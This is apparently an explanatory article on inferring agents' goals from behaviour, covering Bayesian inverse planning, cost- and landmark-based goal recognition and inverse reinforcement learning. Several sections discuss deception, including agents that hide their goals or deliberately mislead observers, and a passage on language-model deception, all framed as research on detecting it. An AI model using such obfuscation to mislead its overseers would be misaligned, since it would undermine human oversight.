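# Inferring other agents' goals from their behaviour, for detecting deception and for coordination

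## What does it mean to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour?

Goal inference is the attempt to work out what an agent wants by watching what it does. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot, a character in a simulation, or a language model that operates software. People infer one another's goals all day without effort. Since the 1970s, researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence have tried to describe how this is done precisely enough for a machine to do it, partly so that machines can work with other agents and notice when one is hiding its goal.

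*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments about a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. From his office door, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then turns back and goes to the Korean truck. Sixteen people watched an animation of this path. They judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, and that he had set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably round the corner. There was no Mexican truck in the scene, so the viewers had inferred a desire for something absent and a false belief about where it was from the map and the student's path.

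### Agents, beliefs and rewards

The viewers are the observers here, and the student is the observed agent. His belief is what he takes to be true of the world, and his desire is what he would like to get. An intention is narrower than a desire because it is a plan the agent has committed to. The student wants Mexican food throughout, but his intention changes once he has looked round the corner. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated pedestrians and reduces intention to the destination a walker has settled on.

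Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and predict their behaviour from those states. The term goes back to a 1978 study by David Premack and Guy Woodruff. According to *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025), they reported that a chimpanzee understood a human experimenter's goals and did not merely copy the movements.

To turn this into a calculation, the observer needs a model of how goals lead to actions. The usual one is the Markov decision process. It lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads from one situation to another, and the resulting reward, which may be negative. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action, not on earlier ones. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives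 golf as an example. The situation is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. The action is a choice of club and shot. The outcome is uncertain, more so for difficult shots, and every stroke has a reward of −1.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of situation and action, based on how much the agent values it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2023) treats the reward function as the formal counterpart of desire. An everyday goal, such as reaching a particular truck, can be expressed as a simple reward function that gives a small negative reward for every step until the agent arrives.

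The basic model assumes that the agent sees the whole situation, so it cannot represent a false belief, which matters in the student's case. In 2017, Baker and his co-authors therefore used an extended version in which the agent sees only what is in its line of sight and updates its beliefs as it moves. Across 73 scenarios, its predictions correlated at 0.91 with people's judgements of desires and at 0.78 with their judgements of beliefs. For a simpler model in which the agent always knows the truth, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. An observer who ignores what the agent believes thus infers its desires less accurately too, at least in scenes like these.

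### Bayes' rule and the softmax choice rule

Planning runs from a goal to actions. Inverse planning runs the other way, and asks which goals and beliefs would have made a planner choose the actions the observer has seen. The tool for this is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The prior is the probability the observer gave a goal before seeing the agent act. The likelihood is the probability that an agent with that goal would act as it did. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal and rescales the results so that they add up to one. These new probabilities are the posterior.

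Suppose a walker is heading for one of two doors and can turn left or right at each junction. An observer initially assigns each door a 50% probability of being the goal. A walker bound for the first door turns left with probability 0.8, and a walker bound for the second turns left with probability 0.3. If the walker turns left, the observer multiplies each door's initial probability by the probability of that turn, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the first door and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the second. Dividing 0.40 by the total of 0.55 gives the first door a probability of 73%. Each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of the first door by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, so a second left turn raises its probability to 88% and a third to 95%. A right turn at the fourth junction would lower it to 84%.

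| Left turns seen | First door | Second door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

Where do 0.8 and 0.3 come from? A perfect planner would always take the best action, and a single odd step would then rule a goal out for good. Most work in the field instead uses the softmax choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality, under which an agent usually picks better actions but sometimes errs:

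P(action | situation, goal) = exp(β × Q) / sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

Q is the total reward the agent can expect, given the goal, if it takes the action and carries on from there. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. With β at 1, a left turn has probability 0.8 if it is worth about 1.4 units more than a right turn, and probability 0.3 if it is worth about 0.85 units less. Doubling β changes those probabilities to 0.94 and 0.16, so one left turn raises the probability that the goal is the first door to 86%. At β = 0 the walker turns at random, so the observer learns nothing about its goal however long it watches.

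The softmax rule is convenient, but it is a strong assumption. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses it and notes that it covers only unsystematic lapses, not other kinds of limited rationality. For example, it does not cover someone who misreads the map in the same way at every junction. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) points out that people recognise what others are trying to do even when they fail, which lets them step in and help. The paper's program models an agent that replans as it goes along, and it can infer goals from paths that include failures and backtracking.

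The 95% also depends on the list of candidates. If the walker is heading for a third door that the observer never considered, the 95% means only that the first door explains the turns better than the second.

### Whether the agent knows it is watched

So far the walker has paid no attention to the observer. Researchers call goal inference in this case keyhole recognition. In intended recognition, the agent knows about the observer and deliberately makes its goal clear through its actions. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) credits both terms to a 1981 paper by Cohen, Perrault and Allen. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) also describes obstructed recognition, in which the agent knows about the observer and works against it.

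An observer at a keyhole may assume, as the calculation above does, that each action serves only the agent's goal. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) found that the vast majority of methods at the time were of this kind. When the agent is helpful, the observer can infer more from each action, because the agent may have chosen it partly to reveal its goal. For example, a walker who wants to be understood may take an early turn that makes sense for only one door. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) describes a single planner that can compute both legible plans for a friendly observer and obfuscated plans for an adversary.

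An agent can obstruct an observer by hiding some of its actions. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, give the example of a computer intruder. Their observer has a library of plans. In the plan for stealing data, an intruder scans the system, breaks in, gains full privileges, copies the data and wipes the traces. The observer sees only a break-in and, later, that the event logs have disappeared. It can still infer that a scan came first, because the plans require one, and that someone ran the clean-up, because the logs are missing. Allowing for up to three unseen actions, the program found nine possible histories, with theft and vandalism equally likely as the goal. Geib and Goldman assumed that every report the observer receives is true and in the right order, but they acknowledged that this is doubtful in a hostile setting.

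An agent can also mislead observers deliberately, which is a worse problem than hidden steps. Suppose the walker is heading for the second door but wants to look like someone heading for the first, and so also turns left with probability 0.8. An observer who knows about the pretence should still give each door a 50% chance after three left turns, since both kinds of walker behave alike. An observer who still assumes that a walker heading for the second door turns left with probability 0.3 ends up 95% sure of the wrong door. Both observers do the same arithmetic, and the second is wrong only because of a false assumption about how the agent chooses.

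### Deception, error and ambiguity

That walker is practising deception, which means intentionally causing a false belief in another agent to bring about some outcome. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) give three conditions for deception: the deceiver intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes something false, and the deceiver does not believe it. They define belief through behaviour, so that an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement to be true and would have acted differently had it known it to be false.

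An agent can deceive without lying. In one of their examples, a defender is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise, and an attacker wants to strike only a weak one. A weak defender would rather retreat, but it silently stands its ground because the attacker then assumes it is strong and stays away. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which adopts the same definition, adds that true statements and strategic omissions can deceive too.

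A mistake fails one of the conditions for deception. Ward and his co-authors imagine a submarine that honestly signals the position of a minefield to another, which receives a garbled message and forms a false belief. The first submarine misled the second unintentionally. In another of their examples, a tennis umpire calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire intends the player to accept the call, but believes it is correct. Mistakes also need to be distinguished from deception in language models, which produce many false statements. *AI Deception* (2025) separates hallucination, where a model makes something up, from deception by whether the behaviour is strategic.

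Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a system in which one coin flip decides whether it trades on insider information and another decides whether it admits this to the user. In a quarter of the runs, the system trades and stays silent. This looks like deceit, but the silence was not chosen for its effect on the user. A transcript of one such run would not show this. To find out whether the effect on the listener mattered, an investigator has to vary what the agent could gain from it.

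Behaviour can also be ambiguous without leading the observer to believe anything false. Pereira describes an agent stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. Once it has put E on D, the observer can't tell whether it is spelling RED or BED until it places the next block, even though it is hiding nothing. Some ambiguity never goes away because, as Doering and colleagues note, any finite stretch of behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify the beliefs and intentions their own definition relies on.

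### Coordination and detection

An observer can also use a posterior over goals to predict the agent's next action. After three left turns, the observer expects a fourth with probability 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 78%. A partner can use that prediction to open the correct door in time. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) applies the idea to unfamiliar teammates in the cooking game Overcooked, where a neural network estimates, for instance, the probability that the other cook intends to fetch an onion.

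Suppose the walker had announced at the start that it was going to the second door. Under the same posterior, that statement has a 5% chance of being true, so the observer has grounds for suspicion but not proof, because the walker may have changed its mind or lost its way. The inferred goal can also concern another agent's welfare. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) used inverse planning to infer whether one agent was helping or hindering another that was trying, for example, to get up a hill. Coordination differs from detecting deception mostly in the observed agent's interests, since a partner benefits when the observer infers its goal correctly and a deceiver benefits when the observer gets it wrong.

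### Where the idea came from

The oldest source of this idea is folk psychology, the everyday habit of explaining what people do by what they want and think. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, its central principle is rationality, meaning that we expect agents to pursue their desires efficiently, given their beliefs. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe inverse planning as applying this principle in reverse, to infer goals from actions. They cite experiments in which infants of six to twelve months expect even simple moving shapes to take an efficient route to a goal.

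Economists infer buyers' preferences from what they buy. This approach, called revealed preference, goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s.

The first artificial intelligence programs to infer goals and plans date from 1978 and worked from verbal descriptions of actions. This work became the field of plan recognition. Goal recognition is the part of the field that infers only the goal, not the steps towards it. Much of the early work relied on logic. In Kautz's best-known example, someone fetches a gun, which could be the start of a hunting trip or a bank robbery, and then goes to a bank. Kautz's system concludes that this is a robbery because one plan is a simpler explanation than two, although a hunter who stops to cash a cheque would look the same. Kautz himself saw the advantage of probabilities, which can reflect that some plans are more common than others.

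Inverse reinforcement learning, the last approach to appear, reverses the usual reinforcement learning problem of finding a policy that earns a high reward. It aims to recover the reward function from observed behaviour. Stuart Russell posed this problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it two years later. In 2009, Baker and colleagues drew on both traditions and, unlike their predecessors, checked the computed goals against the judgements of people watching the same scenes.

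## How does an observer pick the right goal from a list of candidates?

With two doors and a few junctions, an observer can write down by hand how likely each turn is under each goal, but this stops working once the agent has hundreds of possible actions. Early programs could recognise only the plans in a library written by experts, like the one Geib and Goldman used for computer intruders. A more flexible option is a planner, a program that takes a starting situation, the available actions and a goal, and searches for an efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

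### Plan recognition as planning

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) starts from the strict assumption that the agent always follows an optimal plan. The observer runs a planner twice for each candidate goal. The first run ignores the observed actions, and the second accepts only plans that include them in the order they occurred. The observer keeps the goal if the second run finds a plan as good as the first run's, and removes it otherwise.

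In one example, an agent is rearranging a tower of lettered blocks to spell YEAR, YEAST or TRAY. Each word takes at least 14 moves. The observer sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E and later pick up T again. Only TRAY has a 14-move plan that includes all three actions, so the observer rules out the other two words. In larger tests with about 20 candidate words, about ten remained after the observer had seen a tenth of the agent's actions, and about two remained after it had seen half.

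This method does not rank the goals that survive, and a single wasted step can eliminate every goal, including the true one. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), dealt with both problems by turning costs into probabilities. For each goal G and observed sequence O, the planner now finds the cheapest plan that includes O and the cheapest plan that does not. The cost difference is

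Δ(G, O) = cost of reaching G with O − cost of reaching G without O

and the likelihood of the observations is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

A large positive difference means that the observed behaviour would be an inefficient way to pursue this goal, so its likelihood given the goal is low. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with the goal's prior. As in the softmax choice rule, β sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to avoid unnecessary effort.

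Ordinary planners don't take observations as input, so the observer adds a marker to the task description instead of changing the planner. The marker switches on only when a plan has included all the observed actions in order. The observer then runs the planner twice, requiring the goal with the marker on to get the first cost and the goal with the marker off to get the second.

Ramírez and Geffner tested this on six kinds of task, including block words, parcel delivery and computer intrusion. When half the agent's actions were visible and the planner always found an optimal plan, the true goal was among the top-ranked goals in every problem. In block words, though, an average of 2.2 words shared the top rank, and each problem took about 24 minutes. A faster planner that stops at the first plan it finds took 53 seconds, but it put the true word at the top only 54% of the time.

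### The café and the library

Suppose a walker starts at (0,0) on a street grid, where each block takes one step. There is a café at (4,6) and a library at (−4,6). The observer initially considers them equally likely destinations, and then sees the walker at (2,2).

| | Café | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route through (2,2) | 10 | 14 |
| Shortest route avoiding (2,2) | 10 | 10 |
| Cost difference | 0 | 4 |
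| Weight, exp(−0.5 × difference) | 1 | 0.135 |
| Probability | 88% | 12% |

The corner at (2,2) is on a shortest route to the café, but someone going to the library would walk four extra blocks to pass through it. The table uses plain exponential weights with β at 0.5. The 2010 formula instead gives likelihoods of 0.5 for the café and 0.119 for the library, which puts the probability of the café at 81%. Both formulas rank the café first, but the choice between them matters when the walker wanders.

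Both versions use only the best plan of each kind and ignore how many equally good plans there are. Of the 210 shortest routes to the café, 90 pass through (2,2). A walker who picked one of them at random would pass that corner 43% of the time, but the 2010 formula gives 50%. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this approximation. It can be very inaccurate when one goal has many equally good routes and another has few.

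Masters and Sardina showed in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017) that the observer can use a simpler calculation for navigation. They first replaced the cost of avoiding the observations with the cost of the shortest route overall. The two costs differ only if every shortest route to a goal passes through the observed points, which never happened in their randomly generated tests. On maps of connected rooms, the change made recognition roughly four to twelve times faster.

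They then dropped the observed path altogether, apart from its last point:

difference = shortest distance from current position to goal − shortest distance from start to goal

For the café this is 6 − 10 = −4, and for the library it is 10 − 10 = 0. The gap is still 4, so exponential weights again give the café 88%. This works because the steps the walker has already taken add the same amount to every goal's cost, so they cancel out. An airport could work out in advance which goal is most likely at each point in a terminal, and start tracking people only where the most likely goal is the gate it wants to protect. However, the ranking doesn't depend on how the person reached that point, so it can't take their route into account.

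### Landmarks as a cheaper test

Cost-based recognition in general tasks still calls a planner for every goal, and again after each new action. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) avoids these calls by using landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches a goal. To put E on D, for instance, the agent must at some point hold E while the top of D is clear. The observer works out each goal's landmarks once, ticks them off as the agent acts, and favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks ticked. If it sees a late landmark, it also ticks those that must have come before, which helps when some actions are hidden.

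In reported results, landmark-based methods had accuracy comparable to other methods, and often higher, in substantially less time. The observer can also use landmarks to shorten the list first and then run a planner on the remaining goals.

However, the result is a score, not a probability, and it can't include priors. It also depends on how the blocks lay at the start, as the example of the agent spelling RED, BED or SAD shows. After the observer sees the agent lift E off A and put it on D, RED has 6 of its 10 landmarks, BED has 5 of 10 and SAD has 5 of 11. The two moves are equally useful for RED and BED, so RED is ahead only because R was already clear on the table. A comparison of costs would leave the two words tied.

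A second version of the method gives less weight to landmarks that several goals share, and scores RED 0.58, SAD 0.44 and BED 0.42. SAD now ranks above BED, even though an agent spelling SAD would have to take E off D again. This can happen because counting landmarks rewards progress but, unlike a cost difference, doesn't penalise detours.

Pereira and colleagues prove that the true goal always ranks first, possibly in a tie, but only if the observer sees every action without error and no candidate goal is part of another. Finding every landmark is, in general, as hard as deciding whether a plan exists, so practical programs use only some of them.

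### Inferring goals and false beliefs together

The methods so far assume that the agent knows its starting situation, so they would work poorly for the student who walked past the Korean food truck to look for a Mexican one that wasn't there. Bayesian inverse planning, as formulated by Baker et al. (2017), handles such cases by treating each combination of desire and belief as a separate hypothesis.

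A small version of the calculation shows how this works. The student has one of six possible rankings of the three foods, and he expects either the Lebanese or the Mexican truck in the spot he cannot see. That gives 12 combinations, which the observer considers equally likely at first. The student makes two choices, and each time he does what suits him with probability 0.9. Walking past the Korean truck suits him if he prefers the truck he expects round the corner. Turning back when he sees the Lebanese truck suits him if he prefers Korean food to Lebanese. Multiplying the probabilities of the two choices gives the likelihood of his path:

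| Ranking, best first | Expects Lebanese | Expects Mexican |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Mexican, Lebanese, Korean | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Korean, Mexican, Lebanese | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Korean, Lebanese, Mexican | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Lebanese, Mexican, Korean | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The entries add up to 1.72, so the combination in the top right has a probability of 0.81/1.72, or 47%. No other combination gets more than about 5%. People who watched the animation also chose the top-right combination. Adding up the right-hand column, the observer is 69% sure that the student expected the Mexican truck.

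Now suppose the observer assumes the student knew all along which truck was round the corner. Only the left-hand column remains, and every ranking in it has the same likelihood, because walking there and back involves exactly one mistake whatever a fully informed student likes best. The observer therefore learns nothing about his tastes from the path. This helps to explain why, in the 2017 study, the model without false beliefs matched people's judgements of desires less closely than the full model did.

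The study measured the model's agreement with human viewers. It did not show that either would be right about a real student, because nobody in the experiment could check a real student's thoughts.

The method also needs a lot of computation and data. Ramírez and Geffner note that the 2009 version of inverse planning requires the value of every action in every situation for every goal, and an unbroken record of what the agent did from the start. Modelling the agent's beliefs multiplies the number of cases further. Ramírez and Geffner's *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011) brought the two lines of work closer together by extending the planning approach to agents that cannot see the whole situation and whose actions have uncertain results.

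### Agents that plan imperfectly

Cost differences and the softmax choice rule both treat a wasted step as a random slip, but people often waste steps because they set off before working out the whole route. For example, a walker who plans only a few blocks ahead might enter a dead end on the way to the café and have to turn back. A cost-based observer counts the detour as evidence that the café is not the goal, even though a short-sighted walker going there would make that detour.

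The program by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues allows for this by modelling how the agent plans as well as how it acts. Its simulated agent searches for a plan for a limited time, carries out what it has found, and then searches again from where it ended up. The observer runs many of these simulated planners at once, each with its own goal and partial plan. As new actions arrive, it extends the plans and gives more weight to the planners that predicted those actions. It doesn't need to find the best plan for every goal. In their experiments, the program inferred goals more accurately than methods based on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

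An observer that doesn't model the agent's planning should at least become less sure when the agent behaves oddly. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, proved that the 2010 formula can make it more sure. Suppose the walker at (2,2) goes once round a block, back to the same corner. This adds four steps to the cost of reaching either destination, so the cost differences rise from 0 and 4 to 4 and 8. The loop doesn't favour the café, yet the café's probability under the 2010 formula rises from 81% to 87%, and a second loop takes it to 88%. The cause is the "1 +" in the formula, which reduces the leading goal's advantage when the differences are small but has little effect when they are large. Plain exponential weights, which lack this term, give 88% throughout.

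Masters and Sardina therefore use exponential weights and reduce β as the path gets less efficient. For each goal, they divide the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the observations. β is the largest of these ratios, raised to a chosen power. If the agent is on an optimal route to at least one goal, the largest ratio is 1. After one loop, the walker's largest ratio is 10/14. If the power is 2, the café's probability starts at 98%, because β now starts at 1, and falls to 89% after one loop, 77% after two and 70% after three. On their test map with three goals, the leading goal's probability fell from 98% on the agent's first visit to a square to 34% on its tenth.

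The adjusted formula ranks the goals in the same order as the 2010 formula, so it cannot correct an observer who has ranked the wrong goal first. On another test path, an agent zigzagged between three goals. The 2010 formula gave the third goal a probability of 98% at one point and the first goal more than 99% about six steps later. The adjusted formula still switched between them, but with less confidence (63% and 60%).

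*Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* discusses 2018 experiments by Berkovitz in which people often recognised the goal of a far-from-optimal motion quickly and took longer to recognise the goal of an optimal one. This result is hard to explain with a method that treats every departure from the best route as noise.

Knowing a person's habits can help an observer infer their goal. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who can walk to the grocery by going north then east, or east then north. The two routes take equally long, but the person always takes the first, which passes a park. If the person sets off east, an observer that assumes only efficiency can't tell whether they are going to the grocery or to the office, which lies to the south-east. An observer that knows the habit would think the office more likely.

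GRAIL learns such habits from recorded examples. For each goal, it trains a policy to imitate agents that were pursuing that goal. It then compares a new path with the actions each policy would have chosen, and picks the goal with the closest match. In a small simulated grid with two goals and habitual routes like these, it identified the goal perfectly after seeing 20% to 40% of the path. A rival program, which learns efficient routes by trial and error, had F1 scores of about 0.3 to 0.5. (F1 combines how often a program is right when it names a goal with how many of the true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.)

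The simplest version of GRAIL scored 0.84 and the rival method 0.57 when there were six possible goals, 30% of the path was visible and the agents kept making needless turns. When the agents took the shortest route, the rival scored 0.87 and the simplest version of GRAIL 0.79, although a more elaborate version of GRAIL reached 0.92. The test agents had the same habits as the agents in the training examples, so these results apply to kinds of agent the observer already has examples of, not to unfamiliar ones.

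In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) built agents that act inefficiently on purpose to hide their destination.

### When the true goal is not on the list

Suppose the walker is going to a station at (8,2), which is not on the observer's list. The walker passes (2,2) and carries on east to the station. By then, the route is 8 steps longer than necessary for the café and 16 steps longer for the library. The gap between the two has grown from 4 to 8, so the probability of the café has risen from 88% to 98%, even though the walker was not going there. Lowering β, as Masters and Sardina suggest, still leaves the café at 92%. If the station had been on the list, the route would have had no extra steps for it, and its probability would have been 98%.

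The observer can see the warning sign in the costs before rescaling them into probabilities, because even the best explanation on the list requires eight wasted steps. A simple safeguard is to add a candidate called "none of these" and give it a fixed weight, for example the weight of a goal with a cost difference of 6. This candidate gets 4% at (2,2) and 73% at the station. But the observer has to decide in advance how many wasted steps are suspicious, and a clumsy walker on the way to the café would also make "none of these" more probable. The extra candidate also doesn't help the observer work out that the walker wanted the station.

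Recent methods can still leave the true goal off the list of candidates. Elhadad and colleagues state that GRAIL, like much of the field, assumes a known, closed set of goals. They add that handling goals outside the set would require extra tools, such as a way to detect unfamiliar behaviour or generate new candidates during the observation. A language model can write a longer list, so that no one has to write the candidates by hand, but that list can also omit the true goal. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had a language model propose 20 hypotheses about an agent's taste in restaurants before applying Bayes' rule.

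The observer's map can have gaps too. If roadworks force everyone going to the library to pass through (2,2) first, the walker's presence there doesn't count against the library, but an observer who doesn't know about the roadworks will wrongly favour the café. Pereira studied a version of this problem in which the observer knows only some of each action's conditions and effects and has a list of other possible ones. Landmark methods that took these possibilities into account recognised goals more accurately than the original methods for most levels of missing information.

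## How can a whole reward function be recovered from behaviour?

A list of candidate goals works well for a walker who wants either the café or the library, but less well for drivers. Of two people driving to the same office, one may pay for a toll road to save ten minutes while the other sits in traffic. An observer that infers only the destination can't tell them apart or predict what either will do when the toll goes up.

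Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list several things a motorway driver balances: keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They say they can drive competently but couldn't confidently state how much weight each deserves. Arora and Doshi (2021) give the example of a driver approaching a difficult merge on a freeway. An observer can easily see the driver's goal, and can also learn from recordings of many such merges how a typical driver trades safety against speed.

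Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) recovers an agent's trade-offs as a reward function. The observer starts with a record of the agent's behaviour and a model of the environment that lacks only the rewards.

### The optimality condition

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) starts with an agent that always takes the best available action, and asks which reward functions are consistent with that. In every situation, the agent's usual action must lead to a future at least as good as any other action would. If rewards depend only on the situation, this becomes

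(T\* − Tₐ)(I − γT\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

R is the list of rewards, one per situation. T\* holds the chances of moving from each situation to each of the others when the agent acts as usual, and Tₐ holds the corresponding chances when it takes action a instead. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent waits for it. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The product (I − γT\*)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward the agent will collect starting from each situation if it keeps acting as usual.

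For example, an agent moves between two rooms, A and B, and can stay or switch at each step. It always goes to B and stays there. With γ at 0.9, being in B is worth 10 times B's reward, and being in A is worth A's reward plus 9 times B's. The condition requires being in B to be worth at least as much as being in A, which simplifies to B's reward being at least as large as A's. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy this, but so do −5 and −4, or 0 and 0. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because all actions are then equally good.

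Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences of their own, which Ruiz-Serra and Harré describe as heuristics. The first favours rewards that make the agent's action much better than the next best one, and the second penalises large rewards. Suppose the rewards in the two rooms must lie between −1 and 1. With a small penalty, the method gives B a reward of 1 and A a reward of −1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of reward, it gives both rooms zero. The agent behaves identically in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the penalty.

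Every part of this calculation is linear in the rewards, so standard software can solve it quickly. But it requires knowing the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations the observer never saw it face. Ng and Russell also devised a version that works from sample paths, which Abbeel and Ng developed further.

### Matching features

A road has far too many situations for an observer to estimate a separate reward for each. Abbeel and Ng describe each situation by a few features, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit another car. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

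reward = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The observer knows the features and has to find the weights. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a driver's expected total reward depends only on the expected discounted total of each feature. Abbeel and Ng call these totals feature expectations. A learner whose totals are close to the driver's earns almost as much reward, whatever the true weights are, so it can perform well without knowing them.

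The learner starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the human driver outscores that policy by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It repeats the search against both policies, adding a new policy each round, until no weights give the driver more than a small advantage over every policy found so far. Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes a limited number of rounds, and that some mixture of the policies then comes close to the driver's performance.

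They tested the method in a driving simulator, in which the car travelled at 56 miles per hour, faster than the rest of the traffic. One of them demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, and the program imitated all five recognisably after 30 rounds, with a person choosing among the resulting policies. The weights behind three of the imitations were:

| Style demonstrated | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
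|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 0.009 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

The signs mostly make sense. The first driver dislikes collisions, the second seeks them and the third hardly cares. But the weights in the last row also imply that the third driver dislikes the right lane almost twice as much as the left. That driver never entered either lane, so the two minutes of driving could not show which was worse. Abbeel and Ng say they cannot guarantee recovering the true reward function. This matters a great deal to an observer who wants to know what the driver would do if roadworks closed the middle lane, but hardly at all to a program that only has to copy the driver on the same road.

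### Maximum entropy IRL

Many different policies can produce the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng's method has no principle for choosing among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one. They choose the probabilities over whole paths that match the observed totals and otherwise favour no path over another. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, and maximising it gives

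P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) is the list of feature totals along the path, w · f(path) is the path's total reward, and Z is the sum of exp(w · f(path)) over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The maximum entropy model applies the softmax choice rule to whole paths instead of single actions. This can lead to different probabilities. Suppose three equally good roads lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. A driver who follows the softmax rule at each junction takes the separate road half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. Under the maximum entropy model, each road has a probability of one third.

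To fit the weights, the observer starts with a guess and improves it in small steps. The direction of each step is the gradient of the log-probability of the observed paths:

gradient = observed feature totals − feature totals expected under the current weights

For example, if drivers make fewer left turns than the current weights predict, the next step lowers the reward for left turns. The weights stop changing once the expected totals equal the observed ones.

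There are too many possible paths to list, so the program works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the routes from each junction. This gives the probability of each turn. The program then works forwards from the start to find how often drivers would use each road. The calculation is exact if each action has only one possible outcome. Otherwise, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour.

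They applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road map had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described the types of road and turn on each route. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the program predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, its predictions overlapped with the actual routes for 79% of the distance. Always predicting the fastest route gave 72%, and a model that applied the softmax rule at each junction gave 77%.

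Speed limits alone thus predicted most of the route, but the learned weights captured more about what the drivers wanted. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all the drivers, so it describes the group's preferences, and any one driver's may differ. An observer can also use the fitted model for goal recognition, by finding which destination best explains the first part of a trip.

### What a toll reveals

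Suppose a toll road saves 10 minutes and costs £2, and drivers take it 80% of the time. Let m be the value of a minute saved and p the value of a pound kept. With only two routes, the maximum entropy model gives

P(toll road) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(10m − 2p)))

For this to equal 0.8, the toll road must be worth ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 units, more than the free road:

10m − 2p = 1.39

This is one equation in two unknowns. Drivers who value a minute at 0.14 and don't care about money would satisfy it, and so would drivers who value a minute at 0.54 and a pound at 2. If the toll rose to £4, the first group would still pay 80% of the time, but the second would pay only 7% of the time. An observer who has seen only the £2 toll therefore can't predict how often drivers would pay a £4 toll.

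Now suppose that drivers facing a toll of £4 for the same 10 minutes pay it half the time. Under the softmax rule, an even split means that the two routes are equally good:

10m − 4p = 0

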